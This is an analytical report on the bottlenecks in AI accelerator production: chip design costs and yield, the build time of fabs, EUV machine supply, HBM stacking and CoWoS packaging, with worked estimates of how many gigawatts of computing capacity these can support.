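If a company buys accelerators for $30,000 each and could have its own made for $10,000, excluding design costs, it would save $20,000 per chip and recover the cost of a $500 million design after 25,000 chips. For a company that fills a one-gigawatt data centre with up to 600,000 accelerators, the design is a small part of the total cost, and the larger risk is that the chip arrives late or performs badly.

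A start-up has no such guaranteed demand. Pope says suppliers hesitate to reserve capacity for a company that may not exist in a year, so MatX looks for buyers first and uses their commitments to reassure suppliers. The design cost therefore favours NVIDIA, which can sell one design to many customers, and the largest AI and cloud companies, which can use their own chips in large numbers.

### A specialised chip on an older node

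A company can avoid some of these costs by using an older manufacturing process and designing the chip more narrowly for AI. *Defying Moore* examines this option at 12 nm, where a wafer costs about 38% as much as one at 3 nm.

The article first estimates how much speed an AI chip gains from a newer node alone. Transistors at 3 nm are about 6.7 times as dense and 2.2 times as fast as at 12 nm, so a chip of the same size could calculate about 14.5 times as fast. But much of the work also depends on how quickly data arrives from memory, which the node does not change. For a language model, the article assigns 64% of the running time to calculation, 26% to memory bandwidth and 10% to other delays. If the newer node shortens those other delays by a factor of 2.6, one of the cases the article considers, the total gain is:

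speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of better transistors make the chip at most about 2.9 times as fast on this kind of work, and a good design might make up that difference.

To test this, the article describes a 12 nm architecture called Galileo, which leaves out parts of a GPU that AI does not need and moves data more efficiently. In simulations on a standard set of AI tasks, one version was on average 2.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's 7 nm A100 at running models and 2.2 times as fast at training them, with a die about 40% smaller. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the newer H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them.

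Nobody has built Galileo, and its performance figures come from a model. The larger version was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the task in the set that most resembles training a modern language model. It has only 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100 and 288 for a Blackwell Ultra. Storing a language model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take at least three Galileo chips.

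NVIDIA's chips have improved too, and a Blackwell Ultra can perform about four times as many 8-bit operations a second as the larger Galileo. Software is also a significant hurdle for new architectures, according to the article. It matters less for the biggest AI companies, which Pope says already rewrite much of their software for each new chip.

Older nodes make the most sense for companies that cannot get leading-edge wafers, such as Chinese firms under American export controls. They do less to increase the world's total supply of accelerators, because Galileo also uses HBM, and AI companies already buy most of the HBM that manufacturers can make.

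### How defects and die size determine yield

Once the design works, the number of usable chips depends on yield. If defects fall on a wafer at random, a die of area A on a process with D defects per unit of area has A × D defects on average. The Poisson formula gives the share of dies with none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The large dies in accelerators measure about 8 square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, such a die has 1.6 defects on average and the yield is about 20%. Halving the defect density to 0.1 more than doubles the yield, to 45%, and halving it again to 0.05 raises the yield to 67%.

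Small dies are much less sensitive to defects. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of one square centimetre has a yield of 82%. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips while most accelerator dies are still defective. Splitting a large chip into several smaller dies helps because the manufacturer can test them separately and throw away only the bad ones. AMD's MI455X accelerator, for example, has 12 logic dies.

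Designers can also make defects less harmful. Pope says that a typical chip has a small single-digit number of defects, and with an average of two, the formula gives only 14% perfect dies. Many chips have spare circuits or can work with some parts switched off. NVIDIA almost never enables every processing unit on its GPUs, according to Wong and colleagues. If a die can tolerate one defect anywhere, the formula becomes:

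Y = exp(−A × D) × (1 + A × D)

For the 8-square-centimetre die, the yields then rise from 20%, 45% and 67% to 52%, 81% and 94%. The 52% and 81% yields are close to the ends of Epoch AI's range of 50–85% for advanced nodes. Real dies differ from this simple model because some defects hit parts that have no spare, which lowers the yield, and because defects often cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts.

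### Why improving yield takes months

To raise the yield, engineers must find which of thousands of steps causes a defect, change that step and check whether the change worked. Inspection during production can reveal some faults within days, but others appear only in electrical tests on finished wafers, so a full trial takes about three months.

If each trial removes a fifth of the remaining defects, three trials would cut the defect density from 0.2 to about 0.1, and six would cut it to about 0.05. If each trial takes three months, the six would raise the yield of the large die from 20% to about 66% in 18 months. Engineers can save time by running several experiments at once or by testing only part of the process on special wafers, but they still have to confirm the result on complete wafers.

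If yield stops improving during a production ramp, a fab can run at full capacity and still ship few chips. For example, a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a year, with 60 large dies on each and no spare circuits, produces about 4 million good dies at 0.05 defects per square centimetre. If engineers cannot get the defect density below 0.2, the fab produces only 1.2 million good dies from the same number of wafers, at almost the same total cost.

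Design errors can also delay a ramp. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server processor in December 2018 but did not reach high volume until the second half of 2021, after six revisions. Ice Lake's successor, Sapphire Rapids, first ran in June 2020, and by mid-2022 Intel had produced 12 versions without approving one for volume shipment. NVIDIA often needed less than a year to reach high volume. SemiAnalysis mainly blames Intel's delays on weak verification and testing. Each revision needed new wafers, new packages and at least some new masks, which took a few months.

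### The learning curve and its limits

Manufacturers usually get cheaper with experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative volume)^−b

The exponent b determines how fast unit cost falls as cumulative volume grows. If each doubling of volume cuts unit cost by 20%, b is about 0.32, and a tenfold increase in volume cuts it to 48% of its earlier level. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 30%, b is about 0.51, and a tenfold increase cuts it to 31%.

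In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They found that production costs fell by an average of 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Companies learned about three times as much from their own production as from the same amount of production by another company. Experience with one generation helped little with the next, with a detectable effect in only two of the seven.

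Their last result is one reason to be careful with the curve at leading nodes, because a chipmaker that moves to a new process loses much of its experience and usually starts again at a higher cost. IBS expects a 2 nm wafer to cost about $30,000 and chips to cost around 50% more than at 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. With a 20% learning rate, a manufacturer would have to raise cumulative volume to about three and a half times its starting level to cancel that 50% increase. Annual product cycles make this harder because each design has little time to build up volume.

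Yield cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much raising it can save. A rise from 20% to 67% cuts the manufacturing cost of each good die by 70%, and a further rise to 100% would cut the remaining cost by only a third. Buyers may not see these savings while chips are scarce, because sellers can keep prices high when their costs fall.

A new node can still be worthwhile if it fits enough extra transistors on the die. Stanford University's data, which show transistor costs levelling off, end around 2016. SemiAnalysis argued in 2022 that the cost per transistor was still falling at 5 nm and 3 nm for customers with large orders. *Defying Moore* estimates that a transistor costs 38% less at 7 nm than at 12 nm, but only 4% less at 3 nm than at 5 nm. The cost per transistor kept falling for longer than the Stanford data suggest, but by 3 nm the decline had almost stopped.

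### What AI tools have saved so far

Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run its models, is a recent example of fast design. It reached tape-out in about nine months, compared with a usual design cycle of 18–24 months, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Roach's *'This is how AI should be used'* (2026) also reports that OpenAI cut typical development time in half.

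It is hard to tell how much of this saving came from AI. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, and OpenAI had an experienced partner in Broadcom, which can supply ready-made blocks. Simple AI chips could also be quick to design before today's tools existed. Pope recalls that Google took perhaps a year to a year and a half to develop its first TPU, announced in 2016, with 20 to 30 people, though he says he does not know the full details.

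AI can also improve the chip itself. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño and improved processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard. OpenAI is also working with AMD on AMD's hardware. Better circuits raise the computing power of each chip, which can matter more than an earlier tape-out when the number of chips is limited.

Design software companies promise much larger savings. Burke reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026) that Synopsys claims its new agent produces verified logic code up to 50 times faster. This is a vendor's best case, not an independent measurement. Even if it held for a whole project, other steps would limit the benefit. Suppose logic design and verification take 12 months and layout takes another six. Making the first part 50 times faster would cut the total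 from 18 months to a little over six, almost all of it layout.

Pope thinks AI could greatly shorten logic design and verification because they resemble software development. He sees no equally clear way to speed up layout, where design-software companies have mostly tried to get better results rather than faster ones. Making the masks and wafers would still take four or five months.

Many engineers use AI, but few use it throughout their work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of errors, write tests and check how much of the design the tests cover. Only 9.0% said they had integrated it broadly into verification. Users most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits, based on their own impressions.

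Bajarin wrote in *Agentic EDA and the Next Revenue Layer in Chip Design* (2026) that most Cadence and Synopsys customers were still evaluating the newest agents in June. Downing reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) that Synopsys planned to make the platform, which has seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of the year.

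Training data is one obstacle. Pope says AI companies have trained their models much less on Verilog than on common programming languages. Chip companies own most real designs and have little reason to share them. MatX would like a model trained on its work, but the AI companies it spoke to wanted to put what they learned into their general models, which MatX's competitors could also use.

So far the survey shows no improvement across the industry. The first-version success rate fell from 14.4% to 5% in two years, and most projects were behind schedule. AI may not have caused this, because chips also became more complex. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%, so each new chip needs roughly 25% more work than one a year earlier. AI tools would have to offset more than that increase every year before design teams of the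 same size could finish sooner.

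## Building the factory and obtaining lithography machines

Making a new chip requires a fab with spare capacity, and by 2026 the leading-edge fabs were full. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel says that a fab takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain.

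### From an empty site to the first wafers

The chipmaker first needs land, permits, water and a large supply of electricity, and getting them can take longer than building the fab. SK Hynix announced a group of memory fabs in Yongin, South Korea, in 2019 but did not start building the first one until February 2025.

Builders then put up the shell, on foundations that keep vibration away from the machines. Inside it they fit out the cleanroom, where the machines will process wafers. Fans constantly push the air through filters, because a speck of dust can ruin a die. The floors above and below hold ducts, pumps and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. The chipmaker cannot install its machines and start making chips until all of this works.

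The chipmaker has to order lithography machines long before the cleanroom is ready. Euronext reports that by July 2026, customers had booked nearly all the EUV machines ASML planned to make through 2027. A company that decided to expand after that would probably have to wait until 2028 for its machines.

When the machines arrive, technicians connect and test them. Engineers then run trial wafers, compare the results with those of a fab that already uses the process, and correct the differences. Each full trial takes about three months, as it does when engineers work on yield. The factory begins ramping up to full volume only after these corrections.

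TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in 2021, moved in the first machines in December 2022 and started volume production in late 2024. Going from the start of construction to volume production took more than three years, even though the process already worked in Taiwan.

IBS puts the cost of a 2 nm fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month at about $28 billion. Most of that money goes on machines, but the building takes the most time, so some chipmakers build the shell early and equip it only when they are surer of demand.

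### Why cleanroom space ran out in 2026

TSMC and the memory makers were both short of cleanroom space in early 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026). They expected TSMC to be unable to fully meet demand for another two years, because it had to finish new buildings before it could install more equipment.

The shortage began with decisions made several years earlier. AI companies started their build-out in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. A fab takes two to three years to build, so one that could have helped in 2026 had to be under way by 2023 or 2024. Memory makers were in a slump at the time. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023 and cut its investment that year by more than half.

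The move to HBM made the shortage of memory fabs worse. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and that the ratio is rising towards four. A memory maker that switches to HBM therefore needs more cleanroom space to produce the same number of bits.

In the short term, chipmakers can raise output only within their existing factory space. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in July that memory makers are planning several very large fabs, but that these will open in phases over the coming years (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

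A chipmaker cannot use an additional lithography machine without factory space to put it in. Patel expects the lack of space to ease as new buildings open, and he thinks the supply of EUV machines will be the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029.

### What an EUV machine does

A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps. Around 20 use EUV light, and the rest use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In each step, light changes the exposed parts of a chemical coating on the wafer, which lets later steps etch the pattern into the material below.

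Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It has four main parts:

- The tin-plasma light source comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego.
- The optics, mainly from the German company Carl Zeiss, guide the light to the mask and then to the wafer.
- The mask stage, made in Connecticut, holds and moves the mask.
- The wafer stage, made in Europe, moves the wafer in the opposite direction.

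The machine exposes an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, shifts the wafer and repeats this dozens of times. According to Patel, both stages accelerate at around 9 g. Each new pattern must still line up with the ones below to within about 3 nanometres.

### Why ASML cannot quickly make many more

Patel says Zeiss makes about 18 mirrors for each machine. ASML plans to build about 65 machines in 2026, which would take roughly 1,200 mirrors, too few for mass production. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small error in their thickness or in the mirror's curve can spoil the image. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. Their skills are so specialised that Zeiss cannot quickly train more people.

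The other parts have long supply chains too. According to Patel, ASML has said it has more than 10,000 direct and indirect suppliers. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then reassembles and retests it there. This takes many months and needs trained installation teams, so ASML has to expand those teams as well as its factory.

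Even so, ASML may expand faster than Patel expected. In March 2026, he thought it could make 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. By July, ASML was planning for about 85 in 2027 and studying 110 for 2028. Fouquet said the company could reach both figures by making better use of its existing cleanrooms, so it would not have to wait for new buildings, as its customers do.

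### Three and a half machines for a gigawatt a year

Patel calculates how many EUV machines are needed to make the NVIDIA Rubin chips for one gigawatt of data centre capacity. He starts with about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory.

Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes for all the 3 nm wafers. Patel puts the total for all wafers at about 2 million. This leaves 0.9 million for the other 176,000 wafers, or about five passes each.

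A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so its yearly output is:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Two million passes a year then require 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for EUV machines, but a higher price would not produce more mirrors right away.

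By Patel's estimate, chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more after that brings the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. If every machine worked only on AI chips, they could support:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants to add a gigawatt of AI computing capacity a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of this output.

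By the same figures, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month at 3 nm can supply the 3 nm dies for about 11 gigawatts a year and needs about 20 EUV machines. The machines cost $6–8 billion at Patel's price of $300–400 million each.

SemiAnalysis has an incentive to draw attention to shortages because customers pay it to track them. But Patel states his inputs, so anyone can change them and see how the result changes.

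### Testing the 200-gigawatt ceiling

Patel's weakest assumption is speed, which he puts at 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current standard EUV machine at 230, about three times as many, and plans 260 for the next model. Machines run below their rated speed because many layers need more light than the standard test uses. Chipmakers also still use older, slower machines, but 75 looks low for 2030. Patel says he left out speed improvements to keep the calculation simple. At an average of 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need about 2.6 machines, and 700 machines would support 267 gigawatts a year.

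Chipmakers can also upgrade machines they already own to make them faster. Many of these upgrades are software, so they require little downtime, according to a July video interview published by ASML (2026). ASML's sales of service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter.

The number of EUV passes per wafer could rise or fall. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC's first 3 nm process was expensive and had yield problems, and that its successor, N3E, uses far fewer EUV layers. Rubin uses one of the later processes, so Patel's 20 passes probably already include this reduction. In memory, the number is rising because manufacturers are replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV one. If a memory wafer needed eight passes instead of five, a gigawatt would require about 2.5 million passes, and Patel's 700 machines would support only about 160 gigawatts at the machine speed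 he originally assumed.

Only some of the lithography machines will be used to make AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips, including processors and networking chips for AI servers, to use just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3 nm family of processes in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI's share of all EUV machines is probably lower, because they also print 2 nm phone chips and ordinary memory.

ASML's expansion raises the ceiling only a little. According to its July results release (ASML, 2026), the company intends to increase the number of low-NA EUV machines it can make by 30% in 2027, from around 65 in 2026, and is investigating another 30% increase for 2028. NA, or numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Low-NA machines are the standard type. The figures exclude the newer high-NA machines, which print finer details and which Intel has begun to use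 in production.

Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that ASML's plans amount to 85 EUV machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML plans the same percentage increases for its immersion DUV machines, which print many of the remaining layers through a film of water, so their number would rise from about 130 to 170 and then 220. A fab without enough immersion DUV machines could not finish its wafers, however many EUV machines it had.

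If chipmakers started 2026 with 275 EUV machines and ASML delivered 65 that year, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, they would have 535 by the end of 2028. Another 110 in each of the next two years would bring the total to 755 by the end of 2030, 8% more than Patel assumed. The table shows the resulting ceilings, using his rounded figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, adjusted for speed.

| Case | EUV machines at end of 2030 | Wafers an hour | AI's share | Gigawatts a year |
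|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | 700 | 75 | 100% | 200 |
| ASML's plans, then 110 a year | 755 | 75 | 100% | 216 |
| Same machines, smaller AI share | 755 | 75 | 60% | 129 |
| Faster machines, smaller AI share | 755 | 100 | 60% | 173 |
| Faster machines, larger AI share | 755 | 100 | 86% | 247 |

Machine speed and AI's share change the result much more than ASML's delivery plans do, because several years of extra deliveries add only a small fraction to the machines that chipmakers already own. Benzinga reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company would deliver 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that these would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries because the 2027 machines are faster.

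In October 2026, Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). If ASML made 130 machines a year from 2028 through 2030, chipmakers would own 815 by the end of 2030, enough for 233 gigawatts a year at Patel's speed.

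These totals are for the end of 2030. Machines delivered that year will add little to 2030 output, because chipmakers still have to install them and each wafer takes months to finish. The 645 machines delivered by the end of 2029 could support at most about 184 gigawatts in 2030 at Patel's speed, if all of them are used for AI.

Even the lowest figure in the table is far above current deployment. Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in the United States in 2026. The 275 EUV machines in use at the start of that year could in theory have supported almost 80 gigawatts of AI chips, but much of their time went to other products. EUV machines were not the limit in 2026, but they may become the main bottleneck later in the decade.

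### Why suppliers build less than customers ask for

A chipmaker that builds too little loses some sales, but if it builds too much, it has to pay for a fab it cannot fill. Spread over five years, the cost of a $28 billion fab is $5.6 billion a year, even when the fab is idle. EUV machines can stay in use for ten years or more, so overbuilding can hold down prices long after a boom ends.

In January 2022, Intel announced two fabs in Ohio and planned to start production in 2025. Its sales then fell, and in February 2025 it postponed completion of the first fab to 2030.

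Suppliers also doubt the forecasts they receive. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that customers interested in a future order have not yet bought anything and can change their plans before ASML delivers the machines. Customers also have a reason to exaggerate their demand during a shortage, because a larger order may secure them a larger share of the supply.

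Patel thinks caution grows along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a certain amount, NVIDIA prepares for slightly less, and its suppliers prepare for even less, in some cases half. For example, if four companies in a row each build capacity for 90% of what the previous one asks for, the last can meet only 66% of the original demand. The most cautious supplier limits how many accelerators can be made, because each accelerator needs all its parts.

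He says that suppliers have repeatedly called his forecasts too high, and that when those forecasts proved right, they said the same about the next year's. Their caution could still be reasonable, because a supplier has to consider not only the most likely demand but also what happens if demand falls short, when the supplier, unlike the forecaster, would be left with an empty fab.

Prepayment shifts some of that risk to the buyer, which can persuade a supplier to build even if it doubts the demand forecast. In an invented example, a fab costs $25 billion and will earn $40 billion if demand lasts, but only $10 billion if demand collapses. The owner stands to gain or lose $15 billion, so building makes sense only if the chance of lasting demand is above 50%. If customers prepay $8 billion towards later purchases, and the owner keeps that money if they cancel, the possible loss falls to $7 billion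 and the fab is worth building if the chance is above 32%.

Long-term contracts work in a similar way if the buyer has to pay even when it no longer wants the chips. ASML says that makers of both logic and memory are signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which encourages them to commit to new capacity. These agreements offer little security if the customer may be unable to pay. Patel recalls that for about four months, companies refused to sign computing deals with OpenAI because they thought it did not have the money, and that they changed their minds once it had raised more.

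By mid-2026, ASML had become less cautious. Dassen said it was preparing for 110 machines in 2028 without waiting for all the orders. Higher prices could also give suppliers more reason to expand. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its EUV machines by more than their improvement in performance, but Dassen told investors that strong demand now gave it more flexibility. Customers order so far ahead that higher prices will take time to raise ASML's revenue. Cleanrooms also take time to prepare, even with higher prices and prepayments, so new commitments in late 2026 will mostly add chips from 2029 onwards.

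### Making AI chips in 7 nm fabs

AI companies could try to get around the shortage by using older fabs. Chipmakers can print every layer of a 7 nm chip with DUV machines if they expose the finest patterns several times, as Chinese companies do. Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea of using 7 nm fabs in his interview with Dylan Patel. Dwarkesh noted that NVIDIA's 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, and the newer B100 only about three times as many. Part of that gain comes from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. He guessed that 7 nm fabs can make around 150,000 wafers a month, about as many as 3 nm fabs, and that they might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity.

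Dylan Patel replied that this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but that peak speed understates how much better the new chips are. Large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, spread one of its models over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and around a tenth of that between racks. Each older chip does less work, so the same model needs more of them and loses more time moving data between them.

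In his main example, he compares NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips running two Chinese models. Blackwell was about 20 times as fast at a given response speed, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

This example is weaker than it looks because both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process. The twentyfold gain therefore came from design, networking and software, and a new 7 nm chip could use some of those improvements. Patel accepts this but says other improvements would not work at 7 nm. He also agrees that companies could put more 7 nm dies in one package, as Huawei has done. But makers of 3 nm chips can do the same and keep their lead.

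The number of wafers is a better measure of how much the older fabs could add. At Rubin's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 150,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 33 gigawatts a year if a 7 nm wafer provided as much computing power as a 3 nm one. Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion FP16 operations a second, 16 times as many as the A100. Rubin has two dies and the A100 has one, so each Rubin die is about eight times as fast. If the 7 nm fabs made only A100s, they would therefore add the equivalent of about four gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. A new 7 nm design that reduced the gap per die to a factor of two would raise that to about 16 gigawatts.

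Four to 16 gigawatts would be useful in a shortage, but the fabs would have to stop making all their other products, and the chips would use more electricity for the same work. The chips would still need HBM. In Patel's calculation, almost half of the EUV passes for a gigawatt are for wafers other than the 3 nm ones, mostly memory wafers. Moving the logic to 7 nm would therefore save only a little over half of the EUV capacity, and less if the older chips needed more memory to do the same work.

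## Balancing logic, memory and packaging

An AI company cannot use a 3 nm die until a packaging plant has joined it to memory. Packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024, and memory was in shortest supply during 2025. In 2026, leading-edge wafers became scarce as well. Memory and wafer capacity can move between AI and other products, such as phones and personal computers.

### How manufacturers stack HBM

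HBM is DRAM built for stacking. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper so signals can travel vertically. It grinds the wafer from about three-quarters of a millimetre thick to a few hundredths of a millimetre, adds solder bumps and cuts out the dies. Machines then stack eight or twelve dies on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. Heat joins the bumps, a filler protects the joints, and the manufacturer tests the stack for faults and speed.

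Memory cells can be defective, as in any DRAM, and very thin wafers crack easily. Stacking adds another risk, because one badly joined layer can ruin all the others. If each layer joins correctly with probability p and the manufacturer cannot repair faults, a stack of n layers has a yield of:

stack yield = pⁿ

If each layer has a 99% yield, the yield of the whole stack is 92% for eight layers and 89% for twelve. At 98% per layer, the stack yields fall to 85% and 78%. Real stacks do better because they have spare connections. SK Hynix said in October 2026, without giving a figure, that yields of HBM4, the memory generation in NVIDIA's Rubin, had exceeded its plan, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

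### Why HBM takes three to four times the wafer area

HBM needs more silicon per bit even before any losses. The copper connections take up space that could hold memory cells, and so do the circuits for a very wide interface. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell Ultra, has 1,024 data connections and HBM4 has 2,048, whereas an ordinary memory chip has 16 at most. Lower yields add to the difference:

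wafer area relative to ordinary memory = relative area per bit ÷ relative yield

For example, if HBM takes twice the area per bit and its yield is two-thirds as high, it uses three times as much wafer area. If its relative yield is one-half, it uses four times as much. These inputs are illustrative, but the results match Chiam and colleagues' estimate of about three times for earlier HBM and nearly four for HBM4. They expect an even higher ratio for HBM4E, the next generation.

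Speed requirements make good yields harder to reach. NVIDIA wants each HBM4 connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second, so that one stack delivers 2.8 terabytes a second. A stack that works but runs too slowly does not add to the supply for Rubin. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to this target than Micron was.

### Joining memory to processors

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is the order of assembly. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers and places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on it. It melts the solder bumps, fills the gaps and encases the parts in a protective compound. Then it cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate. Blackwell uses a version called CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring, so the package does not need one large sheet of silicon.

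Heat is the main difficulty. The materials expand by different amounts, so a package can warp and pull its joints apart, and larger packages warp more. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-L had poor yields until a mask change solved the problem by late 2024. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS yields were above 98% by May 2026. At 98%, each Blackwell Ultra that ships uses 294 gigabytes of memory, counting memory lost in failed packages, compared with 303 at 95%.

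Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC already makes packages five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and it is developing packages nine and 14 times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). A 300 mm wafer has the area for at most 16 packages of the current size, nine of the next and five of the largest, but it holds fewer in practice because rectangles do not fill a circle. TSMC is therefore working on square panels to replace the round wafers.

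Forecasts of CoWoS capacity in wafers per month can mislead because fewer packages fit on a wafer as packages get larger. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to expand from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. If all packages meanwhile grew from five exposure areas to nine, doubling the wafers would produce only about 11% more packages, though each would hold more computing power.

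### What Epoch AI's component data show

The most detailed public estimates of who uses these components come from Epoch AI's 2026 study of NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon. The study starts with the number of chips of each type sold per quarter, which Epoch infers partly from revenue. Epoch adds unsold stock, including 600,000–700,000 H20 chips that American export rules stopped NVIDIA from selling to China. It then shifts the totals earlier by the usual manufacturing time and estimates component use from die sizes, memory per chip and yields.

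Epoch also has to estimate world supply to calculate the companies' shares. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and Epoch adds about a tenth for other manufacturers. For HBM, it divides a supplier's revenue by that supplier's market share. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures.

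The four companies took most of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but little of its advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates the logic share at about 10%, 11% or 12%, depending on the method. The highest figure, from its analysis of supply constraints, assumes that factories make logic dies 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. It therefore compares 2025 chips with wafer output from September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC made fewer wafers than in calendar 2025.

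The companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for almost $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | $19.4 billion |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
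| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | $30.1 billion |

Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch's. Epoch estimates that NVIDIA used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The largest gap is for Google's chips in 2024, which Epoch puts at 51,000 wafers and JP Morgan at 70,000. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom designed for other customers. But analysts often rely on the same industry reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

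Companies do not report sales or stocks by chip model, and the die sizes, yields and prices are estimates. Epoch AI does not count the parts that Google and Amazon have in stock, so it probably understates their use. Epoch trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, because a small error in timing can move many chips from one quarter to the next. The study measures HBM in dollars, so a rise in spending can reflect higher prices as well as more memory.

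In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four companies or was unaccounted for. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM at the time, before American export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks in December alone.

### From packaging to memory to 3 nm wafers

Packaging was the first bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then increased capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a month at the end of 2025, and the companies' share fell to between 83% and 86%.

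Meanwhile memory became scarcer. The four companies took about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. NVIDIA's purchases alone nearly tripled, mainly because Blackwell Ultra has more than three times as much memory as the H100 of 2022. The export controls cut off most Chinese buyers, which freed some HBM for American companies, but not enough to meet their demand.

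In 2026, 3 nm wafers became scarce too. NVIDIA, Google and Amazon all moved their main accelerators to TSMC's N3 family of processes, which AMD already used for an accelerator. Chiam and colleagues estimate AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are far higher than Epoch's 10–12% because they exclude the older 5 nm family and include the processors and networking chips in AI servers.

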